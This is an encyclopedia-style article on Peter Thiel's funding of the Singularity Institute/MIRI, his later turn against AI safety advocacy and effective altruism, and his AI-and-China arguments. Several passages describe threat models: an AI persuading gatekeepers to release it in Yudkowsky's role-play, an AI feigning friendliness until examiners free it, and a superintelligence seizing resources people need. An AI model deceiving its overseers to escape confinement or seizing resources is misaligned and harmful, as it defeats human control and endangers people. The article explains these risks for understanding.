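# Peter Thiel's turn against AI safety advocacy and effective altruism

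## Thiel, the Singularity Institute and effective altruism before the break

Peter Thiel is a German-American investor and political donor, and one of the first wealthy people to fund work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In late 2005 he began donating to the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit whose staff wanted any machine smarter than people to be safe for them. By 2025 he was telling paying audiences that people who want to stop or slow AI for safety's sake are helping to prepare the rule of the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy. SFist's *Peter Thiel Speaking in SF Tonight, Thinks He Knows Who the Antichrist* (2025) announced one such lecture on 15 September 2025.

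Thiel came to the United States from Frankfurt as an infant. He studied philosophy and then law at Stanford University, where he met the French thinker René Girard, whose theory that people copy one another's desires influenced him. In 1998 he co-founded what became the online payment company PayPal, and he was its chief executive when eBay bought it for $1.5 billion in 2002. He launched Palantir, a data-analysis company, in 2003 and still chairs it. In 2004 he became the first outside investor in Facebook, paying $500,000 for about a tenth of the company, and in 2005 he started the venture capital firm Founders Fund with two PayPal colleagues. His fortune was estimated at $37.7 billion in October 2026.

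### What the institute feared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Its first stated mission, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders at first wanted to speed up the creation of such a machine. "Singularity" is the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's term for the creation of an intelligence greater than ours, after which he thought nobody could predict the future.

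Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, would not necessarily follow human morality. Roughly, he argued that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to make the next, and might pass from human ability to something far greater before anyone could react. Greater intelligence would make it better at reaching its goals but would not by itself make those goals kind. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, so a system that placed no value on people would have a reason to take what they need to live. Anna Salamon of the institute said at a conference in 2009 that smarter machines might get rid of us because our matter is not in the best arrangement for their purposes. Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* also reports that she compared controlling such a process,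 once under way, to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb.

Yudkowsky debated the speed of the climb at length with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. He had also tested an obvious safeguard, keeping the machine locked up, through role-play in 2002. He played a confined AI that could only talk, and a volunteer "gatekeeper" decided whether to release it. The first two gatekeepers both let him out. Two games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil raised the same difficulty in 2009, when the philosopher David Chalmers suggested testing a new AI inside a sealed computer. Kurzweil objected that an AI cleverer than its examiners could act friendly until they released it.

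In those years, Yudkowsky thought researchers had to work out how to give a self-improving AI goals that people could live with before anyone built one. The institute was not asking governments to stop the technology.

### Why an optimist paid for it

That remedy suited Thiel, who explained his reasons to the journalist Ronald Bailey at the institute's conference in September 2007, in an interview Reason published as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He said he gave to worthwhile causes that no market would support, with benefits spread thinly over all humanity and a horizon of 20 to 40 years. He considered such causes too long-term for companies and too odd for governments or universities. He called the institute "a great example" and cited research into longer life as another.

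Bailey also asked him about Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had urged humanity to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel agreed that the dangers were real but rejected Joy's proposal. He argued that if virtuous people abandon a technology, evil people will develop it. A ban in the United States would leave the Chinese military or terrorist groups free to carry on, so a ban could work only under "a totalitarian world-state". He concluded that free countries should "hit the accelerator really hard". Thiel gave reasons why controls would have to be worldwide, but not why worldwide controls would have to be totalitarian, a claim that much of what he has said since relies on.

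Two years later, at the October 2009 conference, Thiel opened his talk by asking the audience which of seven futures worried them most. Reporters for Reason and the journal The New Atlantis estimated the show of hands. By their estimates, 5 or 10 per cent chose killer robots and 10 or 15 per cent chose a totalitarian state. About 30 per cent chose a biological catastrophe, and as many chose the last option, that the singularity would take too long to happen, which was also Thiel's answer. Without rapid technical progress, he said, rich countries would not grow fast enough to meet their needs, and Americans might end up saving 40 per cent of their incomes and retiring at 80.

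His hosts had little reason to take this as dissent, since they too hoped for a good singularity. The New Atlantis reported that Thiel, on a panel with Yudkowsky at the same event, said that once he had learned of the singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". The institute's 2007 fundraising appeal, which Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) reprinted, spoke of "the opportunity and the risk", so a donor could give for either reason. A biographical note on Thiel, Cato Unbound's *Peter Thiel*, described the institute simply as a promoter of AI development. In these years Thiel spoke publicly mostly about the opportunity.

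### What he gave

The Singularity Institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI's donor list, *Top Contributors*, lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. Only four donors rank higher, and one of them, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, is ahead by less than $5,000. The Thiel Foundation's total may include gifts from other people that Thiel's matching offers attracted, because MIRI counts such gifts for recent donors and leaves open whether it does so for past ones. Thiel began by offering to match up to $100,000 in gifts between December 2005 and February 2006, and he joined the board of advisers that February. He helped pay for the first Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Some accounts call him a co-founder of the summit with Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, though Timelines Wiki credits its launch to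 Tyler Emerson, then the institute's executive director. The advance notice, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, listed Thiel as a speaker alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2013 he also spoke at the first effective altruism summit, by which time the movement had taken up the institute's cause.

In May 2007 Thiel backed a second matching drive for the institute, of $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) publicised it. In late 2010 he invited rich acquaintances to an evening for eight unconventional nonprofits, including the institute, and offered to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per group. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* put attendance at roughly 200, which would cap the institute's share of his match at about $200,000.

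The Thiel Foundation's tax filing for 2014, *Return of Private Foundation* (2015), lists almost $8 million in grants, of which $250,000, or about 3 per cent, went to MIRI. Leverage Research, the group that organised the effective altruism summit, received $400,000. Newbigin House of Studies, a Christian study centre in San Francisco, received $500,000, and smaller grants went to scholars of Girard's ideas, so Thiel was already spending heavily on religious thought while he still supported AI safety. The foundation also gave $29,167 to Vitalik Buterin, a young programmer on its fellowship scheme who later became MIRI's second-largest donor, with $5.4 million.

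Thiel got something in return for his support. According to the journalist Keach Hagey (2025), Yudkowsky helped connect Thiel with the founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought, and influenced his early investments in AI.

### Existential risk and effective altruism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as the second kind, so Thiel's fear of a world-state and Yudkowsky's fear of a hostile machine are both fears of existential risk. AI safety advocacy is public and political work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, including calls for regulation, a slowdown or a halt. The institute did little of it while Thiel was a donor. MIRI turned to it in 2023 and now seeks an international agreement to stop progress towards AI more capable than people.

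Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. One of its founding arguments comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that anyone who passes a child drowning in a pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins a good pair of shoes. Since a donation to the right charity can also save a child at a modest cost, people who can afford to give ought to do so. The argument depends on there being a charity that demonstrably works, and for many early members that was the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.

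The effective altruist argument for moving from bed nets to AI rests on multiplying a small probability by a very large number of lives. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. If a small research group could achieve that, it might do more good than any charity for the poor. The weak point is that nobody can measure the reduction. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised objections of this kind in 2012 in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, whose work he found speculative and hard to assess. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he later helped found, has since given the institute, now called MIRI, $15.9 million, more than any other donor.

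People moved between the two camps as well. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of the institute's circle, taught classes at the first Effective Altruism Summit in the summer of 2013. CFAR's *Helping Effective Altruists Be Even More Effective* credited Leverage Research with masterminding the event. *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism*, an early map of the movement, counted both groups as part of it. HuffPost counted about 60 people at the summit, which was held in a house in California. MIRI and the career advice group 80,000 Hours both sent people. According to The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit*, Singer spoke by video link on the first evening.

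Thiel spoke on the second. The fullest account is a few lines in *Effective Altruism Summit* by Holly Morgan, who had helped to build two of the movement's early organisations. Thiel said that the world needs new technology more than it needs globalisation, by which he meant copying existing technology from place to place. He called the first going "from 0 to 1" and the second "from 1 to many". Morgan asked him why technological progress was good at all, given that it had led to factory farming and the suffering of vast numbers of animals. He answered that shifting resources from globalisation to technology would be good for everyone, including the developing world.

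Morgan's summary does not mention AI, but it is too short to show that Thiel left the subject out of his talk. The talk fits poorly with the movement's best-known work. Bed nets are an old invention, and sending more of them to places that lack them is a plain case of going from one to many. The night before, Singer had cited a charity that does this as proof of the case for giving.

*Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), a post on Yudkowsky's website LessWrong by the organisers of the next gathering, said that reducing existential risk was more than ever a part of effective altruism. Thiel gave the keynote that August. He stopped donating to MIRI soon afterwards, when he had come to find its view of AI too pessimistic.

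### The Antichrist and the katechon

Thiel has since referred repeatedly to the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition is a deceiver who rules the world before its end. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the effective altruism movement's own forum, interprets Thiel's use of the term as meaning a figure who promises peace and safety but delivers a stagnant global state.

In the second chapter of Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, the katechon (Greek for "restrainer") is the power that holds back the Antichrist. Paul does not say what it is, and later Christians have proposed candidates including the Roman Empire and the preaching of the gospel.

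### Timeline

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Thiel matches gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000 |
| 13 February 2006 | Thiel joins the institute's board of advisers |
| 13 May 2006 | The first Singularity Summit meets at Stanford, with Thiel among the speakers |
| May 2007 | Thiel backs a $400,000 matching drive |
| September 2007 | Thiel tells Reason that a ban on dangerous technologies would need a world-state |
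| October 2009 | Thiel tells the Summit that his main worry is a singularity that comes too late |
| Late 2010 | Thiel presents the institute and seven other nonprofits to wealthy guests |
| January 2013 | The institute becomes MIRI |
| Summer 2013 | Thiel speaks at the first Effective Altruism Summit |
| 2014 | The Thiel Foundation gives MIRI $250,000; Thiel gives the keynote at the second summit |
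| About 2015 | Thiel's gifts to MIRI end |
| From 2018 | Thiel links AI with central control and with the race against China |
| 2023 | Thiel speaks on world government at Oxford |
| November 2023 | Thiel warns Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, about AI safety believers on his staff |
| January 2024 | MIRI announces its move to policy work and public communication |
| 2024 | Thiel develops the world-government argument at Stanford |
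| June 2025 | Thiel discusses stagnation and the Antichrist in a *New York Times* interview |
| 15 September 2025 | Thiel lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco |
| 16 September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Autumn 2025 | Thiel takes his argument to *First Things*, an American religious journal |
| 2026 | Thiel lectures in Rome, and Catholic writers reply |
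| By October 2026 | Thiel lectures in Nashville |

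## How Thiel parted from the Singularity Institute

Thiel explained most fully why he gave up on the institute in two speeches about seven years later. Stanford (2022) listed the first, "The End of the Future", in the programme of an academic freedom conference on 4 November 2022. Thiel told the audience that he had been "peripherally" involved with some rationalist and futurist groups in the East Bay, the Berkeley side of San Francisco Bay. He said that people at the Singularity Institute in the 2000s saw themselves as building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work that people can. They thought it would be the most important technology in history and meant to make sure it was friendly. Around 2015 he realised that they no longer seemed to be working very hard on the AGI and had become more pessimistic about it, and he described this as a change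 from transhumanist to Luddite in 15 years.

Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and Thiel uses the name for anyone who wants to stop or sharply restrict a technology.

Thiel told the story again in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribed the passage. In this version, the institute had pushed "a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", and its people wanted faster progress with a little care. When he reconnected with them in 2015, he found something closer to an "escapist Burning Man camp". They now seemed to think AI was bad on balance and to want to slow it down.

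Both accounts are Thiel's recollections, and the Oxford speech does little to corroborate the Stanford one. The blogger agoat4zazzie called it a remake of the Stanford speech in *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*. Thiel described making AI friendly as half of the institute's purpose at Stanford, but within two months, at Oxford, he
 presented it as a condition, although he had just said that people in the field around 2003 expected to work hard at it. The 15 years fit only if he was counting from the institute's founding in 2000, since he had been a donor for less than ten.

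The date he gives for the break is better supported. His foundation was still giving to the institute in 2014, and *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a 2024 post on the rationalist website LessWrong, said he had been absent from that community for roughly a decade.

### What the institute was doing while he paid

Some evidence supports Thiel's memory that he was funding people who were building an AGI. Timelines Wiki lists the institute's official missions up to 2013, and those from the first ten years were to build something.

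| Period | Stated aim | Place of building an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | Create a friendly, self-improving AI | The whole aim |
| From May 2007 | Develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI | The whole aim |
| 2010 to 2012 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, foster research on safe AGI, and improve humanity's odds of surviving new technology | One aim among several, with theory first |
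| From 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact | A last item, to be done "as necessary" |
| From January 2024 | Win an international agreement to halt progress towards such AI | None until people understand such systems much better |

Some of the institute's early work matched its stated aims. In 2001 it started Flare, a programming language for writing AI, and dropped it two years later. In September 2007 it made Ben Goertzel, a researcher who wanted to build an AGI himself, its director of research. The following July it helped him found OpenCog, an open-source project to build one. The institute was then planning to spend $188,000 of a $391,000 budget on research, with OpenCog first on the list, so a donor at that point would have seen people trying to build a thinking machine.

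He would also have seen why they wanted to make it themselves. Yudkowsky had moved from trying to speed up AI to trying to make it safe well before Thiel's first gift in December 2005. His *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, discussed how to keep a self-improving system's goals in line with human interests. In 2005 he was writing about AI for a scholarly volume on global catastrophes. At Oxford, Thiel described the institute as accelerationist, but that description mostly fits the years before he began funding it.

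Outsiders could also see the Singularity Institute's concern with safety. The Reason article that carried Thiel's interview from the 2007 conference described the institute's chief goal as making sure that smarter machines would be friendly to humans. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating AI. In a 2011 planning document, the institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

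The best account of the staff's daily work comes from an interview with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell in February 2011 (Karnofsky 2011). Yudkowsky was turning his essays on rationality into two books. Others were writing papers to win academic respect, running a programme that gave visiting fellows room and board, or planning an expert panel on muddled subjects such as nutrition. The staff did not list building an AGI among their activities. They said they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a friendly AI, which might one day cost several million dollars a year, compared with the roughly $500,000 they were spending then.

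The theoretical part of that groundwork centred on how a machine could keep rewriting its own code while keeping the same overall goal. This is difficult because small errors accumulate. If each rewrite had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the goal would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. A designer would therefore want something close to a proof that the goal carries over, and in 2011 nobody knew how to write one. An impatient donor can see this kind of work as a way to avoid building the machine, rather than as a step that comes before building it.

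Karnofsky asked why the institute had no patents or products to show, and suggested that it try speech recognition or translation. The staff answered that their mission was to see a friendly AI built before an unfriendly one, so publishing advances that would help anyone build an AGI could work directly against it. The institute was therefore already holding back knowledge that might speed up AI, four years before Thiel says he noticed a change. Thiel had supplied $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the institute had received over the previous year, and the staff named him as one of their two most impressive endorsers.

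### The years around the break

The people around the institute changed between 2010 and 2013. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's history of OpenAI and its chief executive, on how Thiel and Yudkowsky worked together. In her account, the Singularity Summit, which they created with Kurzweil, became over six years a meeting place for futurists, transhumanists, AI researchers and science fiction writers. Many of these people looked forward to the singularity, and Thiel did much of his public speaking about AI among them. The DeepMind founders, whom Yudkowsky had helped him meet, were building AI in earnest. In this setting, the institute looked like part of a movement to bring the technology about.

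Between 2010 and 2013, the institute moved away from publicly promoting the singularity. Goertzel's work with the institute ended in 2010. Michael Vassar, its president, left in 2012 to start MetaMed, a company selling personalised medical research, and Thiel put $500,000 into it. The institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University that December and became MIRI in January 2013. Michael Anissimov, who had run its public advocacy for the singularity, left the same month. The people who stayed worked on the mathematics of safe AI and held far fewer public events.

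Someone who had known the institute through the Summit and came back in 2015 could reasonably have found it gloomier and less focused on building, but "Luddite" is harder to justify for that year. MIRI got a new executive director, Nate Soares, and ran workshops on subjects such as logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It also helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI risk to wider attention. A decade later, MIRI (2025) told donors that its main focus until about 2022 had been technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. This is the institute's own account, but it fits the workshops and the 2013 mission statement, which still allowed for building such a machine.

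The loss of Thiel did MIRI no lasting financial harm. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.

### From building to a halt

Thiel told both audiences that "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", which Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong in April 2022, had confirmed his suspicion, and he read out its opening. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to give an AI goals that suit people), or even try very hard to. Since survival was out of reach, he wrote, the aim should be to help humanity die with "slightly more dignity". At Stanford, Thiel compared this to the Peoples Temple handing out Kool-Aid. More than 900 members of the sect died at Jonestown in 1978, most of them from a poisoned drink.

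The comparison misrepresents the post. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so any doubling of the odds earns the same credit, whether they start at one in ten thousand or one in a hundred. People could therefore keep doing useful work without having to believe it would succeed. He added that he did not mean people should accept death and give up the fight, since that would not improve the odds. He published the post on April Fools' Day and teasingly left readers to decide how seriously to take it.

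Thiel was right about the pessimistic mood, though. *Peter Thiel at the Oxford Union* quotes Yudkowsky's expectation that research would "at best" let somebody at DeepMind give a speculative warning about "enormous inscrutable tensors", the arrays of numbers inside an AI system. In June 2022 he made the case without the joke, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. One of its main arguments is that engineers normally learn from failures, but no one would be left to learn from the first failure of an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The method for controlling such an AI therefore has to work the first time, under conditions that nobody can fully rehearse on weaker systems. Yudkowsky thought no one had a method that came close.

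In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide, indefinite halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI models. MIRI itself turned to policy and public communication that year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted by Gizmodo, Yudkowsky asked governments to "put a simple stop to the race for superintelligence by international treaty". By Thiel's definition this position is plainly Luddite, at least toward one technology.

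The real disagreement is over whether it matters who builds superintelligence, as the word "anyone" in the book's title suggests. Thiel argued in 2007 that evil people will develop whatever virtuous people give up. His argument rests on the assumption that a technology does good or harm depending on who has it. In 2011 the institute's staff still thought in similar terms, since they wanted a friendly AI to arrive before an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that nobody can control a superintelligence built with current methods. If they are right, it makes no difference whether good or bad people build it, and there is no benefit in building it first. Thiel's old argument for speed regains much of its force if they are wrong. He did not address this question in either speech, and complained instead about people who had lost the will to build.

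### Who changed?

The institute certainly changed in the direction Thiel describes, from wanting to build a safe AI, to working out the theory of one, to asking governments to prevent anyone from building one. His dates fit less well. The institute was well into its retreat from building AI by 2011, when he was one of its largest donors, and it called for a halt about eight years after he says he saw that coming. The pessimism he saw in 2015 may have been real, but the 2022 post probably sharpened his memory of it.

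There is less evidence that Thiel changed his mind about the technology. He wanted to speed it up in 2007, and in a later interview for the Hoover Institution he said he was "still on the accelerationist camp", while granting that new technologies are at least double-edged. But he has not dismissed the danger. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously" (*Political Theology*, Conversations with Tyler, February 2024). That August he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that if people were headed for the glue factory like old horses, it would probably make him "want to become a luddite too". He also told Rogan that he did not like the effective altruists but thought they were winning the arguments.

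Thiel's opinion of the people who warn about AI changed. He had funded and advised Eliezer Yudkowsky. In November 2023 he warned Sam Altman about AI safety believers at OpenAI, and in September 2025 he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer", referring to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

Thiel gave Cowen another objection, unrelated to AI. He said medieval thinkers trusted the intellect and thought the will was weak, while modern people tend to do the reverse. He compared effective altruists and East Bay rationalists to Calvinists, who in his view think people are too depraved to reason well. He said rationalists look rational from outside, but among themselves they treat the mind as "spaghetti code", a tangled program that can never be right and can at most be a little less wrong. The last phrase mocks the name of Yudkowsky's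 website, LessWrong. Yudkowsky does teach that human judgment is full of bias, but he does so to help people correct for it, which suggests he doesn't think reason is hopeless. He finished the essays that set out this view in 2009, and Thiel kept donating for about five more years, so the objection poorly explains a break in 2015.

The remaining possibility is that Thiel misread the institute from the start. He knew about its concern with safety, which he described himself at Stanford, but he seems to have missed that its support for building AI always depended on the AI being safe. People who want a powerful machine only if it is safe will want to stop it once they decide that nobody can make it safe in time. Gizmodo's remark that Yudkowsky has been saying basically the same thing for decades is true of his premises about the danger, which have changed little since about 2003. But his remedy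 changed as he became less hopeful that the danger could be dealt with.

Misreading explains more about 2015 than the other two possibilities do, because it accounts for why Thiel felt abandoned by people whose stated purpose had barely changed since his last donation. Thiel partly conceded this when he told the Stanford audience that the danger was perhaps "deeply in the logic of the whole AI program for decades", since nobody could ever know that a superhuman AGI was aligned. He also said that people had avoided this problem for 20 years, but Yudkowsky had been working on it since at least 2001, and Thiel had helped to pay him for about half of those 20 years.

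## AI, central control and the race with China, from 2018 on

Thiel's best-known early remark about AI was about centralisation, not superintelligence. At Stanford on 31 January 2018, the historian Niall Ferguson asked him and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, what could be done about authoritarian governments that use technology to suppress freedom. Thiel replied that technology was pulling both towards centralisation and away from it, and that "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist", as Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) reported. "Crypto" here means cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. According to CTOvision, he first said that crypto decentralises and AI centralises, then offered the political labels as a more ideological way to put it.

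### Why AI would favour central control

Bitcoin works without a bank because thousands of computers each keep a copy of the payment record, and no single owner can rewrite it. The AI of 2018, by contrast, mostly favoured central control. A face recognition program learns from a huge collection of images, and it is most useful to someone who also has cameras to capture faces and identity records to match them against. An organisation with more data can build a better system, which then helps it collect still more. A government with such a system can watch a whole population without a vast network of informers.

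Thiel explained his reasoning at more length in a 2019 talk, which Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel* (2021) transcribed. He said that people in 1969 expected a few giant computers to run everything, and that people in 1999 expected the internet to break up large institutions. By 2019, he said, the consensus was again that power would be centralised, with Google and "Google-like governments" controlling the world's information. He called AI "totalitarian", said that communist China loved it, and suggested that Silicon Valley was "way too enamored" of it. In another speech that autumn, which Boing Boing (2019) quoted, he compared AI and big data to the eye of Sauron, the all-seeing villain of *The Lord of the Rings*.

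Thiel used "communist" to mean surveillance more than economic planning. In January 2020, Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution asked him whether AI would overturn the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner could gather the information needed to run an economy. In their published conversation, *China, Globalization, Capitalism, Silicon Valley, Political Correctness, and Exceptionalism* (2020), Thiel said the effect was unclear and the talk about AI was somewhat exaggerated. But he expected "more powerful Leninist controls", under which farmers could still sell cabbages in the market while face recognition tracked them everywhere.

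The claim holds up better for surveillance than for AI in general. Developers have since published capable models that anyone can run on their own machines, although only rich companies and states can afford to train the largest. Thiel acknowledged that technology is in some ways neutral. But he told the radio host Hugh Hewitt in the interview *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines* (2023) that it can still have a political "valence", or leaning, and that AI's was "centralizing, controlling". He also described China as a country "deranged by technology".

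### Google and the Chinese military

Thiel's second argument was that AI is a weapon. He opened the National Conservatism conference in Washington on 14 July 2019 by attacking Google, the owner of DeepMind. Free Malaysia Today's *Peter Thiel urges US probe of Google's 'seemingly treasonous' acts* (2019) reported that he called DeepMind's kind of AI a potential "military weapon" and said Silicon Valley had been more dishonest about this than the nuclear physicists of the 1940s. He wanted the FBI and the CIA to ask Google whether foreign spies had infiltrated its "Manhattan Project for AI" (quoted in Gruber, 2019).

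He developed the case that August in a *New York Times* article. "Forget the sci-fi fantasy", he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Peter Thiel blames Silicon Valley elitism for Google's AI work with China*. He argued that existing AI was powerful because of its use in ordinary tasks such as computer vision and data analysis, which help an army gather intelligence or break into enemy networks. He granted that AI also has civilian uses but complained, in lines quoted by Gizmodo, that the usual story of a single "A.I." set against all of humanity left out this dual use. That story resembles the one his former friends at MIRI told, so by 2019 he was already treating their fear as a distraction from the question of which country has the technology.

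Thiel based his charge against Google on two of its decisions. The company had opened an AI lab in Beijing in 2017, and it had given up Project Maven, a drone contract with the Pentagon, after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter. Fox Business reported that Thiel quoted former defence secretary Ash Carter as saying that someone working in China cannot know whether a project is for the military. In a later discussion, The Nixon Seminar's *Big Tech & China* (2021), Thiel said that China fuses civilian and military work, so Google was "effectively" working with the Chinese military. He also said Google insiders had told him they might as well hand the technology over, since China would steal it anyway.

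Google denied working with the Chinese military, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. President Trump promised to look into the matter. His treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, then said that he and Trump had met Google's chief executive and found no evidence of work with the Chinese government or military, according to Su (2019), in *The question of 'patriotism' in U.S.-China tech collaboration*. This rebuts the accusation of a direct partnership, but it does not fully answer Carter's point that nobody can tell where the results go. Gizmodo criticised the *Times* for not telling readers that Thiel sat on the board of Facebook, a rival of Google.

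In 2011 the Singularity Institute had refused to publish advances that might help anyone build an AGI. Thiel now wanted Google to keep its advances from China. Like the institute, he treated the spread of knowledge about AI as dangerous, but he feared who would own the AI rather than the AI itself.

### What he told Joe Rogan in 2024

When Thiel went on Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, Rogan made what was by then the usual case for racing China. He said that China would go "full-steam ahead", so the United States would have to do the same, and that nobody could regulate AI in America while others left it alone. Thiel disagreed, according to the transcript in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. He said he did not trust the Chinese Communist Party, but that its leaders were fanatical about keeping control, so they might put brakes on AI that Silicon Valley would not.

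His evidence was Beijing's treatment of its own internet companies, which gave the Communist Party new ways to control people but also gave people a way to organise. Thiel guessed that such technology had an 80 per cent chance of strengthening the party and a 20 per cent chance of loosening its grip, and suggested that the 20 per cent had been too much for the party to accept. Officials had pushed aside Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, and other executives whom China had celebrated a decade earlier. If the party reasoned about AI in the same way, Thiel said, China might not even be "in the running".

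He called all this very speculative and offered the counterargument that the party might overrate its power and lose control of the technology. He also thought military competition would make AI more dangerous. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its human pilot, so armies have a reason to make the drone autonomous. He saw the logic of each such step but no "good endgame".

### The pope as a "useful idiot"

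Two years later Thiel was making Rogan's argument. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical that called on governments to regulate AI. On 30 June, on a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, Thiel said that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists", and the audience laughed. Nobody was recording the panel, according to The News International's *Tech billionaire accuses Pope Leo XIV of aiding China on AI* (2026), so the wording comes from a CNN report, Walters's *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (2026), in which Thiel accuses the pope of serving "inadvertently" as a "Chinese communist agent".

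Thiel repeated the charge with more care in Berlin on 24 September, in a podcast released on the day the publisher Axel Springer gave him an award. He said that China's rulers would not listen to the pope but that some Americans might. He said he was calling Leo only a "useful idiot", a Cold War insult for someone who serves the communists without realising it, and not an agent. Constantin (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China*, adds that Thiel blamed Americans, not Beijing, for the American backlash against AI. Hale (2026), in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists*, a critical account by a supporter of the pope, notes that Thiel conceded "maybe it was too harsh" before repeating the charge.

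The argument has five steps:

1. The United States and China are racing to build advanced AI, and the country that leads will gain power over the other.
2. A public appeal for restraint works only where people can hear it and press their government to act on it.
3. Americans and their allies can do this. The Chinese Communist Party will ignore the appeal.
4. The appeal can therefore slow only the American side.
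5. Slowing one side in a race helps the other, whatever the person making the appeal intended.

Thiel thinks even a modest delay would matter because of China's population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so its economy would be as large as America's if its output per person reached only a quarter of the American level. At the same level, China could have four times the output and perhaps four times the military. He told the Nixon Seminar that parity therefore means the West "is losing". On this view, China doesn't need to invent anything if it can copy while the Americans wait.

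Some replies at the time criticized Thiel's manner. The church historian Massimo Faggioli told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel had a war mentality, in which anyone not working with us is working for the enemy. The criticism fits the fifth step, where Thiel treats an unintended effect as a kind of service. Judged only by effects, Thiel has served Beijing too. When a former national security adviser asked him in 2021 how America could stay ahead in AI, he answered that there were many aspects of the technology "we don't want" to pursue too much, because AI is what a surveillance society needs. He added that China was willing to use AI that way and the West was not, so the restraint he described was one-sided.

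Hale objected that Thiel never disputed a sentence of the encyclical. The five steps indeed leave out the question of whether AI is dangerous. If it is, a reader has to weigh the benefit of slowing down against the harm of helping China.

### Does restraint have to be one-sided?

Several of Thiel's statements weaken the first step. He told Robinson in 2020 and Hewitt in 2023 that the two countries would stay closely matched for a long time, because China frightens its neighbours as it grows and drives them towards the United States. If so, a pause of some months would be unlikely to decide anything. He also guessed, speaking to Rogan, that China might not be in the running. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disputes the picture of a race, objecting, in CSET's summary, that the first country to reach a finish line does not automatically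 win at AI. Thiel's remarks in 2021 support her objection, since he thought America led in the basic science while China was ahead in applying it to surveillance.

A decisive race is more plausible if someone is about to build a superintelligence, because the first to have one might dominate everyone else. This assumes that someone could control it, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

The largest gap is in the fourth step. An appeal to one government can produce one-sided restraint, but an agreement that each side can check does not have to. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) argued for mixing competition with cooperation when Thiel was attacking Google. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1987, when they agreed to destroy a whole class of ground-launched missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. They did not trust each other, and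 no world government enforced the treaty. Such agreements can fail. The United States withdrew from this one in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, but it had lasted for three decades.

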